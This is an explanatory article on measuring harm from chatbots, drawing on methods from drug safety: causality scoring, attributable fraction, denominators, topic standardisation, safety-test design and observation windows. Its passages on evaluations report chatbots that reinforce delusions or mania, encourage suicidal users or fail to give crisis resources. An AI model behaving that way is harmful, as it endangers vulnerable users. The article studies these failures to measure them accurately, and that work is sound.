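With the WHO-UMC system, lowering the threshold from "certain" to "possible" raises the number of drug reactions counted about sixfold. In the Danish study of psychiatric records, an entry only had to be "compatible with" harm, which is closest to the WHO-UMC category "possible".

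The assessors often disagreed. Two assessors judging the same case chose the same category 71% of the time with the WHO-UMC system and 46% of the time with the Liverpool tool. Whichever method they used, one assessor favoured "probable", another "possible" and another "unlikely".

### Scoring a case step by step

The Naranjo scale, which researchers at the University of Toronto published in 1981, replaces the overall judgement with ten scored questions. According to the scoring instructions in LiverTox, a US government reference work on liver injury from drugs, a total of 9 or more means the drug was definitely the cause, 5 to 8 means it probably was, 1 to 4 means it possibly was, and 0 or less means its role is doubtful. The scale was meant for drug trials, but applying it to a chatbot shows what an assessor would have to decide.

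Suppose a man whose brother has bipolar disorder starts talking to a chatbot for an hour a day. Over six weeks this grows to eight hours, and he becomes convinced that he has discovered a new law of physics. He has also been smoking a lot of cannabis, which can bring on psychosis. A psychiatrist admits him to hospital and prescribes antipsychotic medication. He also stops using the chatbot, and he recovers within a month.

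| Question | Answer in this case | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Do earlier reports establish this reaction? | Yes, if the assessor finds the published cases convincing | +1 |
| 2. Did it begin after the exposure? | Yes | +2 |
| 3. Did it improve when the exposure stopped? | Unclear, because he also took medication | 0 |
| 4. Did it return when the exposure resumed? | He did not resume | 0 |
| 5. Could something else have caused it on its own? | Yes, the cannabis | −1 |
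| 6. Did it return with a placebo? | Not applicable | 0 |
| 7. Was there a toxic level of the drug in the body? | Not applicable | 0 |
| 8. Did it get worse with more exposure? | Yes | +1 |
| 9. Has he reacted this way before? | No | 0 |
| 10. Is there objective evidence of the event? | Yes, the psychiatrist observed it | +1 |
| Total | Possible | 4 |

The fifth question matters most here. If the assessor decides that the cannabis could not have caused the episode on its own and rules out other explanations, the answer adds 2 points instead of subtracting 1, and the total rises to 7, or "probable". Even "do not know" would make the rating "probable", with a total of 5. The brother's illness does not affect the score, because under the instructions a risk factor is not an alternative cause. But if the man had bipolar disorder himself, the assessor would have to decide whether it had made him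 vulnerable to the chatbot or could have caused the episode without the chatbot.

The point for the eighth question is also doubtful. People who are becoming manic may stay up all night talking to a chatbot, so the increase in hours of use could be a symptom of the illness.

A first episode involving a chatbot can score above 8 only if the person uses the chatbot again and becomes ill again, which no responsible doctor would arrange. The instructions waive this requirement only where the causal link is already well known. A researcher who counted only "definite" cases would therefore find almost none, however harmful chatbots were.

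Assessors still disagree when they use a scoring method. In *Imputation of adverse drug reactions* (Varallo, Planeta and colleagues, 2017), a hospital pharmacist and three pharmacy students in Brazil applied ten methods to the same 44 cases. The team measured agreement with kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.20 for the Naranjo scale and 0.36 for the WHO-UMC system, which tied for the highest of the ten. Mouton's assessors, who were much more experienced, reached 0.61 with the WHO-UMC system.

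Expert review can still remove many doubtful cases. *Improving the assessment of adverse drug reactions using the Naranjo Algorithm* (Murayama, Sakuma and colleagues, 2018) covers 3,459 hospital patients in Japan. Physicians reviewed 1,579 suspected drug reactions and accepted 997, which lowered the rate from 46 reactions per 100 patients to 29. They accepted 94% of cases that scored at least 5 on the Naranjo scale, so the scale matches expert opinion fairly well. But a review of individual cases can't show whether expert opinion matches the true cause.

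Causality ratings also depend on where the cases come from. For *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment Tool*, seven investigators rated 37 case reports from a pharmacy journal. Fewer than 1% of their ratings were "unlikely", compared with a third of the ratings made with the same tool in Mouton's hospital sample. Doctors tend to write up their more convincing cases, so published reports are a poor guide to how many suspected cases are real. The same is probably true of chatbot cases that reach newspapers.

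### Comparing people with and without the exposure

A comparison of groups avoids having to decide what caused any particular case. Let *p*₁ be the rate among people with the exposure and *p*₀ the background rate, meaning the rate among comparable people without it. Then:

excess risk = *p*₁ − *p*₀

attributable fraction = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) ÷ *p*₁

The excess risk is the share of exposed people who have the problem because of the exposure. The attributable fraction is the share of cases among exposed people that would not have occurred without the exposure. If 6% of chatbot users become depressed in a year and 5% of comparable non-users do, the excess risk is one percentage point and the attributable fraction is one in six. Researchers often know only the ratio of the exposed group's rate to the unexposed group's, *RR* = *p*₁ ÷ *p*₀. They can still calculate the attributable fraction as (*RR*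 − 1) ÷ *RR*.

*Effect of statin therapy on muscle symptoms* (Reith, Baigent and colleagues, 2022) compared muscle symptoms across 19 trials in which 123,940 people took either a statin or a placebo without knowing which. Over a median of 4.3 years, 27.1% of the statin group and 26.6% of the placebo group reported muscle pain or weakness. The rate ratio was 1.03, which means the drug caused about 3% of the symptoms reported in the statin group (the attributable fraction). Counting every statin user with muscle symptoms as harmed by the drug would overstate the harm more than thirtyfold.

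Almost all of the excess occurred in the first year, when the rate ratio was 1.07. The statin caused about 11 extra reports per 1,000 people that year, or about one report in 15.

Serious muscle damage, or myopathy, affected only 0.08% of the statin group and 0.04% of the placebo group. But the rate ratio in the first year was 3.04, so the statin caused about two-thirds of the cases in the statin group that year. Because there were so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 30% to 85%. Muscle pain is common in people in their sixties, so a broad definition mostly counts pain unrelated to the drug. In this example, raising the severity threshold greatly reduces the number of cases but makes each one more likely to have been caused by the drug.

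Another advantage of rate ratios is that they can depend less on how hard researchers look for cases. The share of people who reported muscle symptoms in the first year ranged from 1.0% to 60.5% across the trials, largely because some teams asked about symptoms much more actively than others. Reith and colleagues found no sign that the rate ratio varied with this share. But the excess risk does vary with the background rate. At a rate ratio of 1.07, it rises from 0.07 to 3.5 percentage points as the background rate rises from 1% to 50%.

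These calculations assume that the groups differ only in the exposure. Random assignment makes that reasonable in a large trial, but it is much less so when people choose for themselves whether to use a chatbot, since those who turn to one for comfort may already be lonelier than those who don't.

Even a perfect comparison measures only the net effect. If an exposure harms some people and helps equally many others, the excess risk is zero. Verkooyen and colleagues describe an early example from psychotherapy. In 1966 the psychologist Allen Bergin re-examined seven studies that had found no apparent difference between treated and untreated groups. More treated than untreated patients had improved, but more had also got worse.

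### Reports of harm from people who barely meditated

In the second meditation-app trial by Beloborodova and colleagues, 10.1% of participants reported distress, and the rate was not significantly lower among those who had barely meditated. That group had only 47 people. Sixteen had only listened to the app's lessons, and 31 had completed only an introductory meditation of about five minutes. The researchers concluded that meditation had probably not caused the distress.

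The comparison is too small to support such a firm conclusion. If about 10% of the 47 people reported distress, that is only about five people, and the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 23%. Meditation would account for about half of the distress among the people who meditated if the underlying rate were 5%, but would appear to protect them if it were 23%.

Participants also chose how much to meditate, so someone upset by the five-minute introduction might have stopped there and been counted in the comparison group, even though meditation had harmed them. The question behind the 10.1% asked about distress that seemed to come from using the app, so a person upset by one of the lessons could correctly answer yes without having meditated.

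The app's users also meditated little, averaging 1.27 hours over four weeks. Participants in Britton's courses averaged more than 32 hours over eight weeks. Even a much larger trial of the app could not rule out harm from that much practice, let alone from a silent retreat.

Some researchers argue that studies miss most of the harm that meditation does. Many trials never ask about harm, and people volunteer far fewer problems than they report on a checklist. People who are harmed may also drop out. A quarter of the people who started the second app trial never answered the questions about distress. If all of them had been distressed, the distress rate would have been 32.8%.

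Others argue that most of these experiences are ordinary distress that would have happened anyway. Both app trials recruited people who were already anxious or depressed, and in both, participants who were lonelier at the start reported distress more often. But the link with loneliness fits either view, because lonely people might have more bad weeks in general or might be more likely to find meditation distressing.

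Better evidence comes from three earlier trials of digital meditation programmes, which had between 343 and 2,315 participants each and randomly assigned some of them to a waiting list. In all three, people with access to meditation were less likely than people on the waiting list to become more depressed or anxious. These programmes are therefore unlikely to worsen depression or anxiety overall, but the trials don't rule out other harm because they didn't ask about distressing experiences.

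Both sides could be partly right, since studies may miss many adverse events and wrongly attribute many of the ones they find to meditation. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to meditate or join a waiting list, then give both groups the same checklist. The questions couldn't mention meditation, because people on the waiting list wouldn't be able to say how it affected them.

### How many ChatGPT users would die by suicide anyway

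Background rates matter even more for a product with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at more than 900 million in February 2026. Worldwide, roughly 9 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT had no effect on suicide and its users died at the world rate, the expected number of deaths among them would be:

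900,000,000 × (9 ÷ 100,000) ÷ 52 ≈ 1,560 a week

This is a rough estimate of background deaths, not a count of deaths that involved ChatGPT. Suicide rates differ several-fold between countries, and ChatGPT's users are not spread across countries as the world's population is. The world's population also includes young children, who very rarely die by suicide and mostly don't use ChatGPT, so the rate for users may be higher than 9 per 100,000. A rate of 5 would give about 870 deaths a week, and a rate of 15 about 2,600.

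Some of these people will have told ChatGPT about their distress in the weeks before they died, so a number of such deaths would be expected even if the chatbot were harmless. What it wrote to them can still be important evidence in an individual case, for example if it encouraged someone who had been hesitating.

The high background rate could also hide a serious problem. If ChatGPT raised its users' risk of suicide by 1%, about 16 more people would die each week, or more than 800 a year. Nobody could detect that increase, or a decrease of the same size, by comparing the number of deaths with the expected number, because the expected number is uncertain by many hundreds a week.

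A trial could avoid this problem by randomly giving some volunteers access to a chatbot and asking others to do without, but it would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual level of statistical significance, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

Researchers would need about 8,100 people in each group to detect a rise from 5% to 6% in the share of people whose depression gets worse. They would need about 260,000 in each group for a full year to detect a doubling of suicides from 9 to 18 per 100,000 a year, and they would have to stop the trial if they suspected it was causing deaths. Trials can therefore measure how chatbots affect common problems such as low mood, but researchers will have to rely on health records and individual cases for the rarest and worst outcomes.

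Following existing users over time is easier than running a trial and can show whether the chatbot use or the distress came first, but it is weaker evidence of cause. For example, someone might start using a chatbot because their relationship is failing, then become depressed a month later because the relationship ended.

### Contributing causes, necessary causes and existing illness

People can agree on all the facts of a case and still disagree about whether to count it, because "caused" has several meanings. A chatbot is a necessary cause of an episode of illness if the episode would not have happened without it. It is a contributing cause if it played some part, even if other causes would have been enough to produce the illness. It can also worsen an existing illness.

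Suppose 100 chatbot users each have a severe psychotic episode in the same year, and somebody knows what would have happened to each of them without the chatbot.

| Without the chatbot | Users | Contributing cause | Necessary cause of an episode | Worsened an existing illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A healthy person would have stayed well | 10 | Yes | Yes | No |
| A person who was already ill would have had a mild episode | 15 | Yes | No | Yes |
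| Other causes, to which the chatbot added, would have led to the same episode | 25 | Yes | No | No |
| The episode would have been the same, and the chatbot played no part | 50 | No | No | No |
| Total who count | | 50 | 10 | 15 |

Depending on the definition, the chatbot caused 50, 10 or 15 of the episodes. If researchers instead compared these people with similar people who did not use chatbots, the result would depend on which episodes they counted. Counting any psychotic episode, they would find an excess of 10, because the other 90 people would have had an episode anyway. Counting only severe episodes, they would find an excess of 25, because the 15 people in the second row would otherwise have had only mild ones. Neither comparison would detect the chatbot's effect on the 25 people in the third row, even though it played a part in their episodes.

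Questionnaires also differ in how they ask about cause. Strauss's interviewees could only say whether an effect was related to their treatment. Verkooyen's patients could attribute an experience entirely to therapy, partly to therapy or entirely to other circumstances, and the researchers counted the first two answers. The 69% with a negative experience therefore include people who thought therapy was only part of the reason.

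The difference matters in disputes over individual deaths. OpenAI is defending lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health, and has described them as complex cases involving "many factors and circumstances". That may well be true, but more than one factor can be necessary for a death to occur. A man might not have died without his depression, and might also not have died without the chatbot's encouragement, so pointing to the depression does not show that the chatbot made no difference.

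## Users, conversations or messages: the choice of denominator

Clinical trials usually divide the number of cases by the number of people. A chatbot company can also divide by conversations or messages, and the rates differ because even a user in crisis sends many messages about other things. In October 2025, OpenAI published rates per user and per message for three kinds of warning sign in ChatGPT conversations.

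| Warning sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% (possible signs of an emergency) | 0.01% (possible signs of an emergency) |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit indicators of potential planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
| Emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% (potentially heightened) | 0.03% (potentially heightened) |

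All six figures measure signs of distress or attachment, not harm that ChatGPT caused. OpenAI described them as initial estimates that might change substantially as its methods improved. The company's February 2026 update on its mental health work gave no new figures.

The per-user rates are three to seven times the per-message rates, so a company that wanted the problem to look small could quote messages, and a critic could quote users. Converting the rates to head counts can make the problem look larger still. The technology newsletter Platformer multiplied the rate for signs of psychosis or mania by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users and got 560,000 people. It also wrote that "millions of people" were sending messages that suggested emotional dependence or plans for self-harm. Each of those two groups is 0.15% of users, or 1.2 million people. OpenAI noted that some users belong to both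 groups, so the combined total could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.4 million.

Head counts also depend on whom a company counts as a user. In August 2026 OpenAI announced more than a billion active users, but according to CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, that total covers all of the company's products, including its programming tool Codex. Applying the 0.07% rate for signs of psychosis to a billion users gives 700,000 people, but this assumes that people programming with Codex show those signs as often as people chatting with ChatGPT.

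### Converting between users and messages

The two kinds of rate are linked by the number of messages that people send. Let *U* be the number of users in a week and *M* the number of messages. If *r*ᵤ is the share of users with a warning sign and *r*ₘ the share of messages with one, there are *r*ᵤ × *U* flagged users and *r*ₘ × *M* flagged messages. Dividing the second number by the first gives:

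flagged messages per flagged user = (*M* ÷ *U*) × (*r*ₘ ÷ *r*ᵤ)

The first bracket is the average number of messages per user. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) studied ChatGPT's consumer accounts, and National Review quotes its figures for July 2025, when 700 million users sent 18 billion messages a week, or about 25.7 each. For psychosis and mania, the formula gives 25.7 × (0.01 ÷ 0.07), or about 3.7 flagged messages a week per flagged user. For emotional attachment, it gives about 5.1.

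These results are rough. OpenAI rounded its rates to two decimal places, so "0.01%" could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%, and that alone could put the 3.7 anywhere from 1.7 to 5.9. The message volume also dates from three months before the rates. Finally, the formula assumes that a user counts as flagged if at least one of their messages does, but OpenAI did not explain how it classified users.

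Still, the calculation shows that the warning signs are concentrated in relatively few people. If every flagged message about psychosis or mania had come from a different person, 0.26% of users would have sent one. That is nearly four times the published rate, so flagged users sent nearly four such messages each on average. The calculation does not show what share of a flagged user's weekly messages these were. Four would be a large part of the 26 messages an average user sends, but someone in a manic state might send hundreds.

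The formula gives a meaningless result for suicide, 8.6 flagged messages per flagged user, because the two rates use different definitions. The per-user rate covers only explicit signs of potential planning or intent. The per-message rate also covers hints and suicidal thoughts without a plan, so it includes messages from people the per-user rate leaves out.

The message volume allows an estimate of how many people the broader definition would cover. At 0.05% of messages, about 9 million messages a week would be flagged. If each came from a different person, 1.3% of users would have sent one. The share can't be much below the 0.15% of users that OpenAI reported as showing explicit signs of planning or intent, since those people should also meet the broader definition. If flagged users sent four or five such messages each, as in the other two categories, the share would be about 0.3%, twice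 OpenAI's figure.

A per-message rate can also change when the number of people in distress does not. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people were sending 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than when they joined. If all users sent 50% more messages while the numbers of flagged users and flagged messages stayed the same, the rate for psychosis and mania would fall by a third, from 0.01% to under 0.007% of messages.

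### Conversations per user

Rates per conversation are equally hard to convert into rates per user. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) compares two collections of chatbot conversations. The full WildChat collection has 4.7 million conversations from 2.6 million users, an average of 1.8 per user. InVivoGPT has the donated histories of 300 people, who averaged 461 conversations each. The researchers accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity.

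Suppose that 0.1% of the conversations in each collection contained a sign of crisis. In WildChat that would be about 4,700 conversations, which could come from at most 0.18% of its users. In InVivoGPT it would be 138 conversations. They could all come from one troubled person, 0.3% of the group, or from 138 different people, 46% of it. The same rate per conversation could therefore mean that a problem affects hardly anyone or nearly half of users. (Part of the gap between the collections comes from time, since the donated histories span about two years on average and the typical WildChat user was active for only a couple of days.)

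A rate per user is better for estimating how many people may need help, because it counts someone in crisis once, however much they write. A rate per conversation is more useful for judging the chatbot's behaviour, because it can respond badly to the same user in several conversations. But many conversations give it no opportunity to do so, and including them makes the failure rate look lower.

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) examined 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot. Several of the researchers, including the lead author, work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. The team looked for conversations in which a user showed a risk of suicide or self-harm and received no crisis resources, such as a helpline number. They found three, all involving self-harm without suicidal intent. That is 0.015% of all the conversations, or 0.38% of the 800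 that a language model had flagged as possibly involving suicide or self-harm.

The denominator for how often Ash fails people at risk should include only conversations that involved a risk, which excludes most of the 20,000 conversations and some of the 800. Ash's own safety classifier had flagged 456 of the 800, and clinicians reviewed nearly all of the rest and confirmed a risk in 80. If all 456 also involved a real risk, the system failed in three of 536 conversations, or 0.56%. If some were false alarms, the rate was higher.

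### Technical and personal conversations

A company's overall rate also depends on what its customers talk about. Sharma, McCain and colleagues measured the share of Claude conversations on each subject that had at least moderate harm potential. Their paper reports 8% for relationships and lifestyle and about 5% each for society and health. The rates below come from Anthropic's web post about the study because it covers more subjects. They are slightly higher than the paper's.

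| Subject | Conversations with moderate or severe potential | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Relationships and lifestyle | 9.5% | Under 8% |
| Society and culture | 6.2% | Under 8% |
| Healthcare and wellness | 5.6% | Under 8% |
| Legal and government | 3% | Under 8% |
| Business and finance | 1.2% | 26% |
| Education and career | Under 1% | 38% |
| Software development | Near 0% | 40% |

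The web post's figures imply an overall rate between 0.9% and 1.9%, though the post doesn't state one. The lower bound is the share of conversations with at least moderate potential distortion of actions. Adding the rates for beliefs and values gives the upper bound, which would be the overall rate if no conversation had more than one kind of distortion. The rate for relationships is therefore at least five times the overall rate. The gap is this large because so much of Claude's traffic is technical.

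Sharma and colleagues first used a smaller model to screen out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, but kept them in the denominator. Another company could reasonably divide by only the conversations that passed the screen. If the screen removed half of all conversations, that company's rates would be twice as high for the same behaviour.

Signs of actual distortion were most common in conversations about society and culture, at about 0.65%, followed by relationships at 0.57% and health at 0.34%. A different subject had the most potential for distortion. A company whose users mostly discuss politics could therefore look better than a dating-advice service on potential for distortion but worse on signs of actual distortion, even if both used the same model.

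### Comparing companies with different traffic

Epidemiologists have a standard method for dealing with this problem, called direct standardization. Florida has a higher death rate than Alaska partly because its population is older, so to compare the states fairly, epidemiologists calculate what each one's death rate would be if both had the same mix of ages. The method works just as well with conversation topics in place of ages.

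Take two invented labs whose models behave identically. At both, 0.5% of technical conversations and 8% of personal ones have a harmful feature, but 95% of Lab A's traffic is technical, compared with 70% of Lab B's. Their overall rates are:

Lab A: 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 8% = 0.875%

Lab B: 0.70 × 0.5% + 0.30 × 8% = 2.75%

Lab B's rate is more than three times Lab A's, although a user with a given kind of question faces the same risk at either lab. To standardize the rates, researchers choose one mix of subjects and apply it to both. If *w*ⱼ is the share of subject *j* in the chosen mix and *r*ⱼ is a lab's rate within that subject, then:

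standardized rate = Σ *w*ⱼ × *r*ⱼ

With a mix of 80% technical and 20% personal conversations, both labs get 0.80 × 0.5% + 0.20 × 8% = 2%.

Overall rates can even make the safer lab look worse. If Lab B improved its model so that only 6% of personal conversations had the harmful feature, its overall rate would fall to 2.15%, still well above Lab A's 0.875%. If both labs had the 80/20 mix, however, Lab B's rate would be 1.6% and Lab A's would be 2%.

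The choice of mix matters when one lab does better on some subjects and worse on others. Suppose a third lab, Lab C, has rates of 0.2% for technical conversations and 10% for personal ones. Its overall rate is lower than Lab A's on any mix with less than about 13% personal conversations, and higher on any mix with more. No single mix can show which lab is safer in general, so labs should publish their rates by subject as well as any standardized total. Readers can then apply the mix that matches their own use.

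Standardization is also useful for comparing one company's rates over time. Chatterji and colleagues found that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of ChatGPT's consumer use. If 0.1% of work messages and 1% of other messages contained a warning sign throughout that period, the shift would raise the overall rate from 0.58% to 0.73%. A reader might blame new models for this increase of about a quarter, even though it came entirely from the change in how people used them. Anthropic found that harm potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had rated. Its possible explanations included changes in who uses Claude and who gives feedback.

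The method can correct only for differences that the categories capture. Conversations in a "relationships" category might be mostly about choosing birthday presents at one lab and leaving violent partners at another, and standardizing by subject would not remove that difference. The categories also must not overlap, or some conversations will count more than once. The shares for just three of Anthropic's subjects (software, education and business) add up to 104%, so its categories overlap and its published rates could not be used in the formula without adjustment.

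### Why hard tests give high failure rates

A safety test also has a mix of conversations, but its designers choose the mix, usually to include as many difficult cases as possible. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives more exact results for the mental health test on which the updated GPT-5 scored 92%. The August 2025 version broke the company's rules in 72.7% of cases, and the updated October version in 7.4%. In a similar test on emotional reliance, the failure rate fell from 49.3% to 2.4%.

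Choosing cases that existing models handle badly makes the older model's failure rate especially unrepresentative. Suppose two models each fail on 5% of all prompts, and their failures are independent. If researchers test both on only the prompts that the older model failed, the older model will fail 100% of the time and the newer one about 5%, even though neither is better.

GPT-5 appears to have improved in ordinary use, but by less than in tests. OpenAI estimated that in real traffic, the update cut the rate of replies that fell short of its standards by 65% in difficult mental health conversations and by about 80% for emotional reliance. In the tests, the reductions were 90% and 95%. A test can therefore exaggerate an improvement as well as a failure rate.

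Tests with simulated users have a similar problem. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, had a language model play 30 kinds of vulnerable user, combining five psychological conditions with six aims, such as getting permission to do something risky. Each kind of user had 27 conversations, three with each of nine chatbots, making 810 in total. Two-fifths of the conversations therefore involved a user with psychosis or mania, while OpenAI found possible signs of either in 0.07% of its weekly users. Simulated users with obsessive-compulsive disorder drew the least concerning replies on average. Replacing some of them with manic users would probably have raised the overall risk score without any change in the chatbots.

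Making the simulated users more realistic does not solve this. According to the *Peer Review File* for the published version of the study, 27 clinicians gave the simulated messages an average of 4.14 out of 5 for realism. These ratings are good evidence that a real patient could have written the messages, but they don't show how many patients write messages like them. Even real transcripts can be unrepresentative. DelusionEval, a test from Stanford, uses 589 conversation histories from 18 people, all of whom reported psychological harm from chatbots.

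Tests can also make chatbots look safer than they are. Weilnhammer's simulated conversations stopped after at most ten exchanges, and concerning replies tended to become more common as conversations went on. A reviewer of the study pointed out that some real users, including some in recent tragedies, exchange thousands of messages with a chatbot. The reviewer also noted that the researchers tested the models through APIs, the interfaces developers use, where models can behave differently than in the apps most people use.

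Several differences in measurement can combine to produce very different failure rates, as they did for Ash. In a test of 30 suicide-related questions, Ash gave a direct answer 11.27% of the time, about 750 times the 0.015% failure rate in real conversations. Using only the 800 flagged conversations as the denominator raises the real-world rate about 25-fold, to 0.38%. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the definition of failure. The test counted direct answers even to harmless questions, such as how to help a suicidal friend, while the study of real conversations counted missing crisis resources. Ash answered the most dangerous questions directly only 0.17% of the time. The test also left out the separate safety classifier that checks real conversations.

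A fixed set of hard cases is still a good way to compare models because, like standardization, it gives every model the same mix of cases. In August 2026 the research organization Transluce published results from more than 50,000 conversations between 77 versions of AI models and 157 simulated users, many of them designed as difficult cases. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the relevant simulations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The gap is strong evidence that the newer models handle these cases better, but a 36% rate in these simulations does not mean that a model reinforces delusions in 36% of its conversations with the public.

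To estimate a rate in ordinary use, researchers also need to know how common the hard cases are. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is as difficult as those in a test, and a model fails in 20% of these and in 0.01% of all others. Its overall failure rate is:

0.001 × 20% + 0.999 × 0.01% ≈ 0.03%

If difficult conversations were ten times as common, the overall rate would be about 0.21%, even with the same test result. OpenAI's October estimates are a starting point for judging how common such conversations are on ChatGPT, but they are shares of users and messages, not of conversations. Also, a conversation with possible signs of mania may be much easier to handle than one chosen because earlier models got it wrong.

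## How long people are observed

OpenAI reported that 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a single week. The figure for a whole year could be about the same or some 50 times as high, depending on whether the same people show the signs week after week. Anyone who publishes a rate like this has to choose when to start counting, when to stop, and whether to count a second event in the same person.

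Studies can miss early harm if they start observing people late. Pauly, Bergmann and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence, predictors and types of unpleasant and adverse effects of meditation*, surveyed 1,370 regular meditators after excluding 140 people with less than two months' experience. Their results therefore could not include anyone who tried meditation, had a frightening experience and quit after two weeks.

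Counting can stop on a fixed date, when the exposure ends, or some time afterwards. For example, rules for reporting crashes of automated cars include crashes within a set number of seconds after the system switches off, because it may switch off just before impact. Counting the same person more than once matters most for lasting problems. A user who shows signs of mania in ten separate weeks is one case in a yearly count of people but one case in each of ten weekly counts.

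### From a weekly rate to a yearly one

Suppose the same people use ChatGPT in every week of the year. If the 0.07% with warning signs are also the same people every week, the yearly rate is 0.07%. If instead every user has the same 0.07% chance each week, regardless of what happened in earlier weeks, the share with signs in at least one week is:

1 − (1 − 0.0007)⁵² ≈ 3.6%

With 900 million users, the first assumption gives 630,000 people a year and the second about 32 million.

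The truth probably lies between these two figures, since an episode of psychosis or mania usually lasts weeks or months. If episodes last *d* weeks on average, and hardly anyone has two in a year, then:

yearly rate ≈ weekly rate × (1 + 51 ÷ *d*)

The 1 stands for people already in an episode in the first week, and 51 ÷ *d* stands for people whose episodes begin later in the year.

| Average length of an episode | Users with signs at some point in the year |
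|---|---|
| 1 week | 3.6% |
| 4 weeks | 0.96% |
| 12 weeks | 0.37% |
| 26 weeks | 0.21% |
| Permanent | 0.07% |

OpenAI could replace this guesswork by counting how many different accounts its system flags at least once in a year. Even two consecutive weeks of data would help. If 75% of the users flagged in one week were flagged again in the next, and that percentage stayed the same from week to week, the average episode would last 1 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 4 weeks and the yearly rate would be about 1%. More weeks of data would be better, because some people relapse and others write nothing alarming for a week in the middle of an episode.

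Outside researchers could look for repeats in chat histories that users donate, but they would need many donors. At a weekly rate of 0.07%, a group of 300 people, the size of the InVivoGPT collection, would have on average only 0.2 people showing signs in a given week.

A yearly rate should also count everyone who used ChatGPT during the year, which is more people than use it in any one week. Occasional users have fewer chances to be flagged. If flags fell on users at random each week, someone who used ChatGPT in only four weeks of the year would have a 0.28% chance of showing signs, compared with 3.6% for someone who used it every week. These rates measure warning signs rather than harm, whatever period they cover.

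### Two cut-off dates in one trial

Researchers argued for years about the observation windows in two trials of rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx until 2004. The first trial, VIGOR, mainly compared how often rofecoxib and an older painkiller, naproxen, damaged the stomach and gut in people with rheumatoid arthritis. It also monitored heart attacks and other cardiovascular events, but the cutoff for counting them was a few weeks earlier than the cutoff for gastrointestinal events. The article reporting the results in 2000 left out three heart attacks, all in the rofecoxib group.

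In 2005 the editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the article, printed the figures with and without the missing cases (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005, *Expression of Concern*). The table shows these figures. A person-year is one person observed for one year, or two people for six months each.

| Heart attacks counted | Rofecoxib | Naproxen | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) |
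|---|---|---|---|
| Without the three | 17 in 2,315 person-years | 4 in 2,316 person-years | 4.25 (1.39 to 17.37) |
| With the three | 20 in 2,698 person-years | 4 in 2,699 person-years | 5.00 (1.68 to 20.13) |

The heart attack rate on rofecoxib barely changed, from 7.3 to 7.4 per 1,000 person-years. The ratio of the two groups' rates rose mainly because the naproxen group had no heart attacks in the extra time, which lowered its rate from 1.7 to 1.5.

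All three missing heart attacks were in patients who had no medical need for aspirin, which helps prevent heart attacks. Including them raised the rate ratio for these patients from 2.25 to 3.00. The editors wrote that leaving out the three heart attacks had led to the misleading conclusion that the risk differed between patients who needed aspirin and those who did not. Even the higher ratio was uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.91 to 12.78.

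According to CMAJ, Merck replied that the three heart attacks had occurred "after the pre-specified cut-off date". Thomas Schnitzer, one of the trial's investigators, gave a longer defence in Pharmaceutical Executive's interview *Thought Leader* (2006). He said that an independent safety board had chosen the date without telling the investigators, and that the investigators outside Merck learned of the extra cases only six months after publication. He also argued that researchers must not change the rules later, and that a fourfold and a fivefold risk are "essentially the same risk".

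The editors told the magazine that authors must report all relevant safety data, including unexpected events. They had obtained a memo showing that at least two of the authors knew, four and a half months before publication, about the three heart attacks.

Schnitzer was right that the two estimates are hard to tell apart, since their confidence intervals overlap almost completely. Fixing the end date in advance also stops researchers from choosing whichever date makes a drug look best. But by Schnitzer's own account, the board set the cardiovascular date while the trial was running. Using two dates also left more time to record the drug's benefits for the stomach than its harm to the heart. The paper could have kept the planned analysis and reported the three later heart attacks next to it.

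### Fourteen days after the last dose

The second trial, APPROVe, tested whether rofecoxib prevented new growths in the bowel. It randomly assigned 2,586 people to the drug or a placebo for up to three years. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) counted thrombotic events, mainly heart attacks and strokes, during treatment and for 14 days after the last dose. At least one event occurred in 46 patients on rofecoxib and 26 on the placebo, and the rate on rofecoxib was 1.92 times the rate on the placebo.

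Ending observation 14 days after people stopped treatment may have cut short the follow-up of some of the people rofecoxib had put at greatest risk. In the rofecoxib group, 32% stopped treatment early, compared with 25% in the placebo group, most often because of an adverse event. High blood pressure, which makes heart attacks and strokes more likely, was the reason for 25 patients on rofecoxib and 7 on the placebo. A 14-day limit is reasonable if a drug's effects end soon after people stop taking it, since later events would then have nothing to do with the drug.

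After the trial, the researchers tried to follow all the participants for at least a year after they stopped treatment, and obtained cardiovascular data for 84% of them. MDedge reported that over this longer period, 76 people in the rofecoxib group and 46 in the placebo group had thrombotic events. The hazard ratio, which can be read much like a rate ratio, was 1.7.

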